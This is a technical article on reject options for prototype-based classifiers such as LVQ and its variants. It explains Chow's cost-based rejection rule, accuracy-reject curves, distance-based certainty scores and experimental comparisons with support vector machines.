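# Reject options for prototype-based classifiers: when to withhold a decision, and what that does for safety

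## Prototype classifiers and the option to reject

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as benign or malignant for a tumour, or road or not road for a patch of a camera image. A prototype-based classifier stores a small number of labelled points, called prototypes, each of which represents part of a class. It gives a new input the label of the nearest prototype, even if the input resembles nothing in the training data. With a reject option, the classifier also computes a certainty score for each input and withholds the label when the score falls below a threshold. The system that relies on the classifier then makes fewer wrong decisions, but it sometimes gets no label when it needs one.

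### The nearest prototype wins

The classifier treats each input, a list of measurements, as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. The prototypes are points in the same space. To classify an input, the program computes its distance to every prototype, usually the Euclidean distance or its square, and assigns it the label of the closest one. Fischer (2016), in *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces*, describes how this rule divides the space into Voronoi cells, one for each prototype. Each cell contains the points closer to its prototype than to any other, and they all get that prototype's label. Where neighbouring cells have different labels, their shared boundary is a border between classes.

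A minimal example has one measurement and two prototypes, with class A's prototype at 0 on a line and class B's at 12. Distance is squared Euclidean, and the border between the classes is at 6, halfway between the prototypes. An input at 4 has a squared distance of 16 to A's prototype and 64 to B's, so it gets the label A. In the literature, d+ commonly denotes the distance to the nearest prototype, here 16, and d− the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, here 64. When a class has several prototypes, d− may not be the distance to the second-nearest prototype, because that prototype may have the same label as the nearest one.

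The rule always assigns a label, because among finitely many distances there is always a smallest (a tie can go either way). The cells therefore cover the whole space, and the outer ones extend to infinity. In the example, every number above 6 lies in B's cell, so an input at 1,000 gets the label B just as an input at 12 does, even if all the training data for B lay between 8 and 16. An input from a third class that was absent from the training data also gets one of the existing labels. The program computes how far the input is from each prototype, but it uses these distances only to find the smallest, and it outputs only the label.

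### The LVQ family

The simplest classifier of this kind keeps every training point as a prototype. It needs no training, but the model is as large as the data. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced, uses a small, preset number of prototypes and learns where to put them. Basic LVQ goes through the training inputs one at a time and moves the closest prototype towards the input if their labels match and away from it if they don't.

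Kohonen's rules were heuristics, and in one widely used version the prototypes could drift apart without end. Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, traced the fault to the balance between the pull that an input exerts on the right prototype and the push that it exerts on the wrong one. Their remedy, GLVQ, derives both movements from a cost. For each training input they compute

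μ = (d+ − d−) / (d+ + d−)

and the cost is the sum, over all training inputs, of an increasing function of μ, for instance an S-shaped one. Training data carry their true labels, so in this formula d+ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, whether or not that prototype wins. The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative exactly when the classifier labels the input correctly. Lowering the cost draws the nearest correct prototype towards the input and drives the nearest wrong one away. For a correctly labelled input the pull is the stronger of the two, and this keeps the prototypes from drifting off. Once training is over and the true label is missing, d+ goes back to meaning the distance to the winner, and μ can no longer be positive. With its sign reversed it is the certainty score known as RelSim.

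A fixed distance treats all measurements alike, although some may say nothing about the class. Biehl, Hammer and Schneider, in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, proposed a scheme that learns the distance too. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) keeps the GLVQ cost and replaces the squared Euclidean distance between an input x and a prototype w by

d(w, x) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w)

where Λ is a square matrix with a row and a column for each measurement. Training adjusts the entries of Λ together with the positions of the prototypes. The effect is that of stretching, shrinking and rotating the space before measuring, so that differences that help to tell the classes apart count for more. Writing Λ as the product ΩᵀΩ guarantees that no distance comes out negative. The localized version, LGMLVQ, gives each prototype a matrix of its own. The borders between cells can then bend, and the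 model can weigh the measurements differently in different parts of the space.

Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) starts from a probability model instead. It assumes that the data come from a mixture of Gaussian bell curves, one centred on each prototype, so that prototype j generates an input x with density

p(x | j) = (2πσ²)^(−M/2) · exp(−d / 2σ²)

where d is the squared distance from x to the prototype, M the number of measurements and σ the width of the bell. Each prototype also has a weight, and the weights sum to one. The estimated probability of a class is the part of the total weighted density at x that comes from the prototypes of that class. Training moves the prototypes so as to raise the estimated probability of the true labels. The highest class probability then serves as a certainty score, Conf, without further work. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based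 Classification*, add a warning about it: RSLVQ aims at the probability of the label given the input and does not try to model the distribution of the inputs themselves, so nobody can take the correctness of its estimates for granted.

People choose prototype classifiers over more powerful models mainly for practical reasons. A model with one or a few prototypes per class is small, and classifying an input requires only a few distance computations. People can also inspect the prototypes, since each is a point of the same kind as the data. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) uses a medical data set in which each of 147 patients with an adrenal tumour is represented by a list of 32 steroid values from a urine sample. With one prototype per class, the trained classifier contains two such lists, which a physician can read. Updating the model also takes little computation,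 because a program can adapt to new data during operation by moving or adding a prototype, without retraining on everything it has seen. This makes prototype classifiers suitable for robots and driver assistance.

Fischer notes a limit to the claim about inspection. Training rewards separation of the classes, so a prototype may end up where it places the border well rather than where the data of its class are typical. This also affects rejection, because if a prototype sits off to one side of its class, the distance to it is a poor guide to how far an input lies from the training data.

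### Withholding the label

A reject option adds rejection to the classifier's possible outputs, which are otherwise the classes 1 to Z. If r(x) is the certainty score of an input x and θ is the threshold, the classifier rejects x when r(x) < θ and otherwise outputs a label. A designer can add this option after training, without moving the prototypes, provided that the classifier yields a certainty score. Fischer and Wollstadt trace the idea to Chow, whose rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the true class probabilities are known. They also list newer names for the reject option, including selective classification and abstention.

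What should happen after a rejection depends on the application. Fischer and colleagues mention further tests or a second opinion for health care, and for cars, switching off the assistance and handing control back to the driver.

There are two reasons to distrust a label, a distinction Fischer credits to Aditya Vailaya and Anil Jain. The input may be borderline, meaning that it lies close to a border between classes or in a region where the classes overlap. Or it may be unfamiliar, meaning that it lies far from all the training data, for example because a sensor is faulty or because the input belongs to a class that the training data left out. In the example, an input at 6.1 is borderline and an input at 1,000 is unfamiliar. Even plentiful training data near 6 may not settle the label, because inputs there belong sometimes to A and sometimes to B. Around 1,000 there are no training data.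 Distance from the border doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs, since 1,000 is much further from the border than any ordinary member of class B.

In *Semantic Classification in Image Databases*, Vailaya (2000) used a small set of LVQ prototypes to estimate how the images of each class are distributed. One task was to determine which of four orientations was correct for a photograph. For this task, he plotted the error against the share of rejected images for outlier rejection, ambiguity rejection and the two combined.

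A true reject is a rejected input that the classifier would have labelled wrongly, and a false reject is one that it would have labelled correctly. A true reject prevents a wrong decision, but the system still misses a decision if it needed a label at that moment and had no other way to get one. A false reject discards a correct label without preventing an error.

In an early experiment on an easy case, Sato and Yamada trained GLVQ to recognise printed Chinese characters, with 500 classes in thirteen fonts and one prototype per class. It labelled 99.95% of 6,500 test characters correctly, compared with 99.89% for an older LVQ version. They noted that rejecting every character with μ at or above −0.02, which was 0.08% of them, would have raised the accuracy on the rest to 100%. A classifier in use does not know the true label and has to compute μ from the winning prototype, so this rule rejects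 the inputs that lie very close to a border. That would have meant about five rejections, of which roughly three were true rejects and two were false. The result shows that the few errors all lay near a border. It is weaker evidence of how a threshold fixed beforehand would have performed, because Sato and Yamada mention no separate data on which they chose it. The experiment also did not test unfamiliar inputs, because every test character belonged to one of the 500 known classes.

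### Reading an accuracy-reject curve

Each threshold gives one compromise between accuracy on the accepted inputs and the accepted share, the fraction of inputs that receive a label. Researchers vary the threshold and plot one against the other to get the accuracy-reject curve. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) proposed this curve for medical classifiers, with the rejected share on the horizontal axis. Later work on prototypes often puts the accepted share there instead, so the same curve can appear in mirror image.

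Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. With no rejection, the accepted share is 1 and the accuracy is 90%, which is where the curve starts. Suppose a higher threshold makes the classifier reject 100 inputs, 40 that it had labeled wrongly and 60 that it had labeled correctly. The accepted share is then 0.9, and 840 of the 900 accepted labels are correct, so the accuracy is 93.3%. Rejection has reduced the number of wrong labels from 100 to 60, but it has also withheld 60 correct ones.

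Accuracy rises whenever errors make up a larger share of the newly rejected inputs than of the inputs accepted until then. In the example these shares are 40% and 10%, so the curve rose even though false rejects outnumbered true ones. Fischer describes a rising curve as one where the classifier rejects more errors than correct labels, which is a stricter condition than necessary. Rejecting 100 inputs at random would on average remove 10 errors and 90 correct labels, leaving the accuracy at 90%. A flat curve therefore means that the score does no better than chance, and a falling curve means that it does worse. A perfect score would rank every error below every correct label, so its curve would reach 100% at an accepted share of 0.9, when all the errors and no correct labels had been rejected.

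At the far end of the curve, the classifier rejects every input. Accuracy can't be measured there because no inputs are accepted, but Nadeem and colleagues set it to 100% by convention so that all curves meet at one point. Just before that point, accuracy is computed from only a few inputs and can fluctuate. Fischer averages her curves over 100 runs, leaves out the end point, and plots only points where at least 80% of the runs have a value.

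Someone who needs a certain accuracy can read across the curves at that accuracy and choose the classifier that rejects least. Someone who can tolerate only a certain rejection rate can read up from that rate and choose the most accurate classifier. Either choice can differ from the classifier that is most accurate without rejection. In one simulation by Nadeem and colleagues, with 50 training examples and 10,000 test examples, a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin) had an accuracy of about 87% when it had to label every input, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had 85%. With half of the inputs rejected, the random forest was more accurate. Two other classifiers in the same simulation were almost equally accurate without rejection. One was more accurate up to a rejection rate of about 45%, and the other was more accurate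 beyond it.

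## Weighing a rejection against a wrong decision

An accuracy-reject curve shows the trade-offs a classifier makes possible, but choosing between them requires a loss for each outcome. Fischer, following Bartlett and Wegkamp, extends the usual error count by assigning a loss of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a wrong label, and b, a number between 0 and 1, to a rejection. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so if a wrong label leads to €2,000 of needless treatment and a rejection leads to a €100 second test, b is 0.05.

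A correct label can also have a cost, since a correct diagnosis may lead to treatment that somebody has to pay for. Fischer and Villmann (2016), in *A Probabilistic Classifier Model with Adaptive Rejection Option*, point out that rescaling the other two costs removes this complication. If an error costs Ce, a rejection Cr and a correct label Cc, the rescaled cost of a rejection is b = (Cr − Cc) / (Ce − Cc).

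### Chow's rule

The best rule for these costs comes from C. K. Chow, who treated the problem for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The derivation looks at one input at a time. Let P be the probability of the most probable class, given the input. If the classifier outputs that class, it errs with probability 1 − P, so the expected cost of labelling is 1 − P. Rejecting costs b whatever the true class is. Labelling is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − P ≤ b, that is, when

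P ≥ 1 − b

and the classifier should reject otherwise. Taking the cheaper option for every input also gives the lowest expected total, so no other rule can do better on average.

If an error counts 20 times as much as a rejection, b is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. An input with P = 0.9 then has an expected loss of 0.1 if the classifier labels it and 0.05 if the classifier rejects it. At b = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.5. With two classes, the reject option is then useless, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

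A threshold of 0.95 means that the classifier withholds many correct labels. Just below the threshold, about 19 of every 20 rejections are false rejects. Rejecting is still the right choice there, because the twentieth label would have been an error, and an error is weighted as heavily as 20 rejections. A large number of false rejects does not by itself show that the threshold is too high.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, show for two classes that the rule's rejection rate is at most the error rate without rejection, divided by b. This is because each rejected input had a chance of more than b of getting a wrong label, and these chances can't add up to more than the total errors without rejection. A classifier that mislabels 10 of 1,000 inputs will, at b = 0.05, reject at most 200 of them. In that worst case the rejections add as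 much loss as the 10 errors they prevent, and in all other cases the rule reduces the total loss.

Chow also found a relation between the two rates. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, writes the threshold as 1 − t, with r(t) for the share of inputs rejected and e(t) for the share of all inputs that get a wrong label. Raising t slightly lets in inputs whose labels are wrong with probability t. Each percentage point of rejections given up therefore adds t percentage points of errors, or

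e′(t) = −t · r′(t)

The total cost e(t) + b·r(t) is lowest at t = b, which is Chow's threshold again. Integrating the relation gives the error rate from the rejection rates alone:

e(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds − t · r(t)

This is a surprising result, because counting rejections takes no labelled data. It holds only if the probabilities are right.

In a two-class problem with P spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which is much harder than most real problems, r(t) = 1 − 2t and the formula gives e(t) = t². Without rejection (t = 0.5), the error rate is 25%. With b = 0.3, the best threshold on P is 0.7 (t = 0.3). The classifier then rejects 40% of inputs and mislabels 9%, and the average loss per input falls from 0.25 to 0.21. A designer might instead cap rejections at 10% without choosing b. That cap gives t = 0.45, which treats a rejection as almost half as bad as an error, whether or not the designer would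 have agreed to that figure.

### When one error is worse than the other

Chow's rule in this form treats all errors alike, which is rarely reasonable where safety is at stake. Suppose that a vehicle has to decide whether the path ahead is clear. Missing an obstacle costs 100, braking for nothing costs 5, rejecting costs 2, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of an obstacle, the expected costs are

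- 100p for the output "clear",
- 5(1 − p) for braking,
- 2 for rejecting.

Outputting "clear" has a lower expected loss than rejecting when p is below 0.02, and braking has a lower expected loss than rejecting when p is above 0.6. Between those values, the system should reject. A single threshold on the highest class probability can't reproduce this rule, because the system needs 98% certainty to output "clear" and only 60% to brake.

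The costs also change which label is best. At p = 0.3 the path is probably clear, but the expected cost is 30 for outputting "clear" and 3.5 for braking. A system without a reject option should start braking when 100p = 5(1 − p), at p ≈ 0.048. Both actions have an expected cost of about 4.76 at that point, so rejection is useful only if it costs less than that.

| Cost of a rejection | Output "clear" if p is below | Brake if p is above |
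|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.048 (never reject) |

The upper threshold is much more sensitive to the rejection cost than the lower one. Raising that cost from 2 to 4 moves the lower threshold by 0.02 and the upper one by 0.4, because the alternative to rejecting near the upper threshold is to risk a false alarm, which also has a low cost. If the cost of a missed obstacle is really 200, the lower threshold halves to 0.01 and the upper one stays the same.

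The same calculation works for any number of classes and any table of costs. The classifier finds the label with the lowest expected cost and abstains when that cost exceeds the cost of rejecting, which is the general rule given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Tortorella derived a reject rule from ROC curves, which plot the share of obstacles detected against the share of false alarms. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects his approach to a generalised form of Chow's rule.

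### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it assumes that the losses from rejections and errors are known and constant. Fischer and colleagues doubt that they are, particularly in systems that keep learning during operation. Dalitz adds that these losses are often hard to quantify, so the values chosen are partly arbitrary. In a control system, the loss from a rejection depends on the fallback and on when the rejection happens, and the tenth rejection in a row may do far more harm than the first.

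Every input must also come from one of the classes in the model, because the class probabilities sum to one over the known classes and leave nothing for an unknown class. Dalitz, who worked on software for reading historic prints, gives the example of a printed symbol broken into fragments. The program treats each fragment as a character and divides all the probability among the real characters, even though the fragment is none of them. Adding an "unknown" class doesn't solve this, because there are no training data for estimating its distribution.

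In the earlier example of two prototypes at 0 and 12, suppose each class is a bell curve of the same width around its prototype. The estimated probability of B for an input at 1,000 is then so close to 1 that a computer will normally round it to 1. Chow's rule accepts that label however small the penalty for rejecting. The rule handles borderline inputs but gives no protection against unfamiliar ones.

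Finally, the proof needs the true class probabilities, and outside of simulations nobody has them.

### Estimated probabilities

The usual approach is to use estimated probabilities in Chow's rule as if they were true. The harm depends on where the estimates are wrong. At b = 0.05, an estimate of 0.90 for a true probability of 0.80 does no harm, since the classifier rejects either way. An estimate of 0.97 for a true probability of 0.90 is a smaller error but does more harm, because the classifier accepts an input with an expected loss of 0.10 when it could have rejected it for a loss of 0.05. Overconfident estimates lead to wrong decisions in this way, while underconfident ones lead to unnecessary rejections. Fischer and colleagues point out that the formal results on such plug-in rules still rely on consistent estimates, meaning ones that approach the true probabilities as the data grow.

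A bare LVQ model yields distances without any probability estimate, and the same distances are compatible with very different probabilities. The input at 4 in the example has squared distances of 16 and 64 to the two prototypes. If both classes are equally common bell curves with a width σ of 3, the probability of A is about 0.94. If σ is 6, the classes overlap more and the probability is about 0.66. With b = 0.2, the classifier should accept the label in the first case and reject it in the second, but it can't distinguish the two cases from the prototypes' positions.

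RSLVQ does model the widths and outputs probabilities, though Fischer and colleagues have reservations about those probabilities. Fischer and Villmann build Chow's costs into the training of a similar Gaussian model, which adjusts the prototypes and the reject threshold together to lower the expected cost. Their report derives the update formulas but leaves numerical tests to later work, so it doesn't yet show that the method makes better decisions.

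Martin Hellman proposed a rule that avoids explicit probability models in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (1970), published the same year as Chow's second paper. The rule takes the k training points nearest to the input and rejects the input if fewer than k′ of them belong to the same class. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, a four-to-one vote produces a label and a three-to-two vote leads to rejection. Hellman proved a bound on the rule's error rate in terms of the Bayes error rate, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier without a reject option could reach.

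The rule still contains a probability estimate, since four votes out of five amount to an estimate of 0.8. Dalitz notes that this estimate is only justified for very large samples, and that Hellman did not suggest how to choose the threshold. With five neighbours, a threshold of 0.95 requires a unanimous vote, which is weak evidence. If the more probable class has a true probability of 0.8, five independent neighbours would all vote for it about a third of the time. The vote also ignores how far away the neighbours are, so an input at 1,000 gets five votes for B and is accepted. Hellman's rule also needs the training points, which an LVQ classifier doesn't keep.

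Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. They leave the estimates unchanged and propose a separate threshold for each class. Suppose, for example, that a model is overconfident about class A and underconfident about class B. It labels 100 inputs A with an estimated probability of 0.96 when the true probability is 0.90, and 100 inputs B with an estimate of 0.94 when the true probability is 0.98. A common threshold of 0.95 accepts the A labels and rejects the B labels, and about 10 of the accepted labels are wrong. Thresholds of 0.97 for A and 0.93 for B also reject 100 inputs, but only about 2 of the accepted labels are wrong. No common threshold can achieve this, because the less reliable group has the higher estimates.

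A common threshold is the special case in which all class-wise thresholds are equal, so the best class-wise thresholds can never do worse on the data used to choose them. They can do worse on new data, because each is chosen from fewer examples. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* reports that the class-wise rule did better in tests on remote-sensing images from several sensors. Separate thresholds help only if the errors in the classifier's estimates depend on the class. If the estimates are too high in one part of a class and too low in another, a designer would need thresholds for smaller regions.

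### Prices, rates and rankings

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and frames the choice mainly as a trade-off between accuracy on the accepted inputs and the rejection rate, which an accuracy-reject curve plots. In some of the methods it covers, the user sets a rejection cost, while in others the user fixes the rejection rate directly. A fixed rate is easier to agree on than a rejection cost. Dalitz shows that under Chow's rule, accuracy on the accepted inputs approaches 100% as the classifier rejects more inputs, so it can't be the only goal. Fumera and colleagues therefore maximised this accuracy under an upper limit on the rejection rate.

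Chow's rule with true probabilities rejects only where the classes overlap. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues also counts inputs as borderline where the model is too simple to follow the true border, a problem that more training data won't fix. This applies directly to small prototype models. With one prototype for each of two classes and plain Euclidean distance, the model's border is a straight line (or a flat surface). If the true border is curved, the classifier will mislabel inputs that fall between the two borders, however much data it has seen.

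They also argue that when a reject option is added after training, the classifier has already been fitted to inputs that it will later reject, and it might have fitted the others better without them. Training the classifier and the reject option together avoids this problem, but it requires an algorithm designed for the particular model and usually more computation. Most designers add the option afterwards and put a threshold on a score. The score often doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks the inputs correctly. But a ranking alone doesn't determine which threshold corresponds to a given b, so the designer has to find that threshold from labelled data.

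## Scoring certainty from distances to prototypes

A designer can build a certainty score from the distances a prototype classifier already computes. In her thesis, Fischer compares five such scores. All five can be calculated by hand in the example with class A's prototype at 0 and class B's at 12. The classifier labels inputs at 3 and 5 as A. The squared distances to the prototypes of A and B are 9 and 81 for the input at 3, and 25 and 49 for the input at 5.

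### Five scores

Conf, which RSLVQ supplies directly, is the highest estimated class probability:

Conf(x) = max p̂(y | x), taken over all classes y

For two equally common classes with bell curves of the same width σ, this becomes

Conf(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d− − d+) / 2σ²))

With σ = 6, Conf is 0.73 at 3 and 0.58 at 5. Conf is the highest of Z probabilities that sum to one, so it can't be lower than 1/Z, although Fischer gives its range as 0 to 1. It is low near the border and identifies only borderline inputs. Computing it takes little work once the model exists. Most of the work is in training, because the designer has to choose a probabilistic model.

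RelSim, the ratio μ from GLVQ with its sign reversed, works with any LVQ model:

RelSim(x) = (d− − d+) / (d− + d+)

RelSim is 72/90 = 0.80 at 3 and 24/74 = 0.32 at 5. It ranges from 0 on the border to 1 on a prototype. The classifier has already computed both distances when it finds the winner, so the score needs only one division and no extra storage. RelSim also drops on the far side of a prototype. An input at −3 is further from the border than an input at 0 but scores lower, at 0.92. Fischer therefore says that RelSim responds to unfamiliar inputs as well as borderline ones.

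Dist is the distance from the input to the border between the two nearest prototypes of different classes, w+ and w−:

Dist(x) = |d+ − d−| / (2‖w+ − w−‖)

To see why this works, let g be the gap between the prototypes and t the input's distance from w+ along the line that joins them. The difference of the squared distances is (g − t)² − t² = 2g(g/2 − t), and dividing it by 2g leaves g/2 − t, the distance to the midpoint. Any sideways offset adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it cancels. In the example, Dist is 72/24 = 3 and 24/24 = 1. Dist starts at 0, has no upper limit, and detects only borderline inputs.

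Fischer's thesis and *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) both print this formula with the gap squared. That version gives the distance to the border as a share of the gap, which is 0.25 and 0.083 in the example. The ranking of inputs stays the same with a single pair of prototypes but can change with several. For instance, an input 1 away from the border between prototypes 4 apart gets the same 0.25 as the example's input 3 away from the border.

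Dist is exact when each of two classes has one prototype. With more prototypes, w+ and w− may not share a border. If class A has a second prototype at 4, the border with B moves to 8. An input at 1 is then 7 away from the border, but the formula uses A's prototype at 0 and gives 5. An exact calculation would require knowing which cells touch. Fischer tried both and found that the approximation gave good results for less effort, so she used it throughout.

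The distance to the nearest prototype can also serve as a score on its own. It is negated so that a higher score means more certainty, which makes −d+ equal to −9 at 3 and −25 at 5. The score has a maximum of 0 and no lower limit, and it needs no extra computation. It measures only how unfamiliar an input is, so an input at −5 also scores −25, although it is 11 away from the border and an input at 5 is only 1 away.

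Comb uses Dist and −d+ together, each with its own threshold, and rejects an input that scores below either one. With thresholds of 2 and −20, the classifier accepts the input at 3. It rejects the input at 5 for being too close to the border and the input at −5 for being too far from the prototype. Comb covers both kinds of doubt, but the designer has to search over pairs of thresholds. With 100 candidate values for each, that means 10,000 combinations instead of 100.

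| Score | Range | Input at 3 | Input at 5 | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conf (σ = 6) | 1/Z to 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | borderline inputs |
| RelSim | 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | both kinds |
| Dist | 0 upwards | 3 | 1 | borderline inputs |
| −d+ | 0 downwards | −9 | −25 | unfamiliar inputs |
| Comb | pairs of values | (3, −9) | (1, −25) | both kinds |

### The same order on different scales

Every score in the table ranks the input at 3 above the input at 5, but a threshold chosen for one score can't be reused for another. A threshold of 0.75 accepts both inputs if the score is Dist, only the input at 3 if it is RelSim, and neither if it is Conf. To accept inputs between the prototypes up to 4 and reject those beyond 4, up to the border, a designer would need a threshold of 0.66 on Conf, 0.6 on RelSim, 2 on Dist or −16 on −d+.

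Conf and RelSim are the easiest to confuse, because both have a maximum of 1. A RelSim of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance that the label is right, since the same distances can correspond to very different probabilities, depending on σ. Even within one model, inputs with equal RelSim can have different risks of error. An input a quarter of the way from one prototype to the other always has a RelSim of 0.80. With σ = 6, Conf at that point is 0.73 if the prototypes are 12 apart and only 0.53 if they are 4 apart. A single RelSim threshold either accepts both inputs or rejects both, which is why some designers set a separate threshold for each cell.

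Some scores depend on the unit of measurement. Converting the example from centimetres to millimetres changes Dist from 3 to 30 and −d+ from −9 to −900, but RelSim remains 0.80 because it is a ratio. RelSim also depends on whether the program squares the distances. Plain distances of 3 and 9 give 0.5 instead of 0.80, so a RelSim threshold from one program may be wrong for another. Both versions rank the inputs in the same order.

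Researchers faced the problem of interpreting such scores before Fischer's work. Cordella, De Stefano and colleagues (1995) proposed a reject option for LVQ in *An Adaptive Reject Option for LVQ Classifiers*. De Stefano, Sansone and Vento (2000), in *To reject or not to reject*, add a reliability measure to a trained classifier that always gives a label. They interpret the threshold as the lowest reliability the user will tolerate. According to Fischer and colleagues, this approach covers LVQ and two other kinds of neural network, and derives its reliability measures from the activations of the output neurons. It also includes an effectiveness function that weighs the costs of errors and rejections, much like Chow's loss. This function is useful because an activation has no natural unit of reliability.

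### Tests with one threshold for all inputs

In *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014) compared the scores on five data sets. They trained RSLVQ, GLVQ and GMLVQ with one prototype per class and applied the same threshold to every input. For each data set, they ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times and averaged the results of the 100 runs.

| Data set | Inputs | Measurements | Classes |
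|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | artificial | 2 | 2 |
| Image Segmentation: patches of outdoor photographs | 2,310 | 19 | 7 |
| Coil: objects photographed from 72 angles | 1,440 | 30, reduced from 16,384 | 20 |
| Tecator: meat spectra, high or low fat | 215 | 100 | 2 |
| Haberman: five-year survival after breast cancer surgery | 306 | 3 | 2 |

The artificial data come from two overlapping bell curves with added uniform noise. Since the distribution is known, Chow's rule can use the true probabilities and gives the best possible curve as a baseline. RSLVQ with Conf came close to this curve. GMLVQ with RelSim or Dist matched it until the classifier rejected more than about 25% of the inputs. Beyond that, RelSim lost accuracy because it began to reject correctly labelled inputs that lay far from the prototypes.

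Fischer and colleagues count plain GLVQ among the models that matched the baseline, but Fischer writes in her thesis that it fell short. She attributes this to the Euclidean distance, which ignores that both clusters are much wider in one direction than in the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because RSLVQ also used the Euclidean distance and matched the baseline. The two methods also place their prototypes differently, and so draw different borders.

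On the real data, Dist and Conf performed similarly for the RSLVQ models, from which Fischer infers that the cheaper Dist can be enough. Three of the five data sets can't support that inference, however. With two classes, one prototype each, equal weights and a common width σ, the formulas above give

Conf(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g · Dist(x) / σ²))

where g is again the gap between the prototypes. Conf rises whenever Dist does, so within any one trained model the two scores rank all inputs identically. For the Gaussian clusters, Tecator and Haberman, the agreement follows from the algebra, whether or not the estimated probabilities are any good. The informative cases are the data sets with more classes. On Image Segmentation the two scores did about equally well, and on Coil Dist was better. Fischer takes the Coil result as a sign that RSLVQ estimated the probabilities badly there.

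GMLVQ with RelSim or Dist did as well as RSLVQ with Conf on the real data, and sometimes better. But that comparison changes the classifier as well as the score. GMLVQ learns which measurements matter, and its labels were often more accurate before any rejection. The result supports using GMLVQ with RelSim, but it doesn't show that RelSim is a better score than Conf.

Comb gave the best curves in nearly all cases, as expected, since switching off one of its two tests leaves Dist or −d+ alone, and Fischer searched for the best pair of thresholds at each point of the curve. She treats the result as a baseline for comparison, not as a practical method. RelSim and Dist came close to it except on Tecator with GLVQ and on Haberman with RSLVQ and GLVQ. −d+ alone did poorly nearly everywhere because it detects only unfamiliar inputs, and most errors in these data sets lay between classes.

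The Haberman data set was difficult for every score. About a third of the patients belong to the smaller class, and the models represented mainly the larger one. In a further experiment, Fischer found that the errors were spread evenly over the range of the scores, so raising the threshold did not change the accuracy.

The experiment in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization – A Comparison of Probabilistic and Deterministic Approaches* (Fischer, Nebel and colleagues, 2014) also compared RSLVQ with a different kind of probability model, a Gaussian mixture fitted to each class separately. Such a model describes where the inputs of a class lie, which RSLVQ does not do. Although the mixture was more flexible, with a separate width for each measurement, RSLVQ was at least as accurate on all four data sets, with and without rejection.

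With the mixtures, Conf's curves also had large gaps on three of the four data sets, because raising the threshold slightly could make the classifier go from accepting many inputs to rejecting all of them. On Tecator, nearly all the probabilities were close to 1. The two-prototype example shows how this can happen. With σ = 1, a computer rounds Conf to exactly 1 for every input below about 3, so no threshold on Conf can separate those inputs, but a threshold on Dist still can. A designer who wants to reject a particular share of the inputs may therefore find Dist easier to control.

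### Against the support vector machine

A support vector machine also has a score based on distance. John Platt's method measures how far an input lies from the machine's decision boundary and converts that distance into a probability, using an S-shaped function fitted to the training data. Fischer used this method as a baseline on the four real data sets. On Tecator and Image Segmentation, the support vector machine was more accurate than RSLVQ and GMLVQ, though rejection narrowed the difference. LGMLVQ, which has a separate distance measure for each prototype, came very close even without rejection. On Haberman, the prototype models did better than the support vector machine. On Coil, the support vector machine made almost no errors, so a reject option had almost nothing to remove.

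The support vector machine's accuracy required a larger model. It kept on average 15 training points for Tecator, 266 for Image Segmentation and 146 for Haberman (more than half of the patients it was trained on), while the prototype models had 2, 7 and 2 prototypes.

*Efficient rejection strategies for prototype-based classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015) concludes that its reject options are comparable to the support vector machine's where LVQ classifiers suit the task. That condition matters because a reject option can only keep or withhold the labels the classifier produces. Where a few prototypes describe the classes badly, the support vector machine starts with higher accuracy, and even the best ranking of the prototype model's errors may not make up the difference. The paper reports nearly all of these comparisons as curves, without a table of accuracies, so "comparable"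 means that the curves are close, with no stated margin.

### Probabilities from pairs of classes

A designer who wants probabilities can also get them from ordinary LVQ models. Brinkrolf and Hammer (2020), in *Time integration and reject options for probabilistic output of pairwise LVQ*, train separate models for pairs of classes and combine the results. Artelt and colleagues describe the fastest version of the method. It trains one LVQ model for each pair of classes, using only the data of those two, and computes RelSim for the new input in every model. An S-shaped function, fitted as in Platt's method, then turns each value into a probability r(i, j) that the class is i, given that it is either i or j. The last step combines the pairs:

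p(i) = 1 / (Σ 1/r(i, j) − (k − 2)), summed over all classes j other than i

where k is the number of classes. The formula follows from the definition of r. If the pairwise values are right, r(i, j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)), so 1/r(i, j) = 1 + p(j)/p(i). Adding this up over the k − 1 other classes gives k − 2 + 1/p(i), and solving for p(i) gives the formula.

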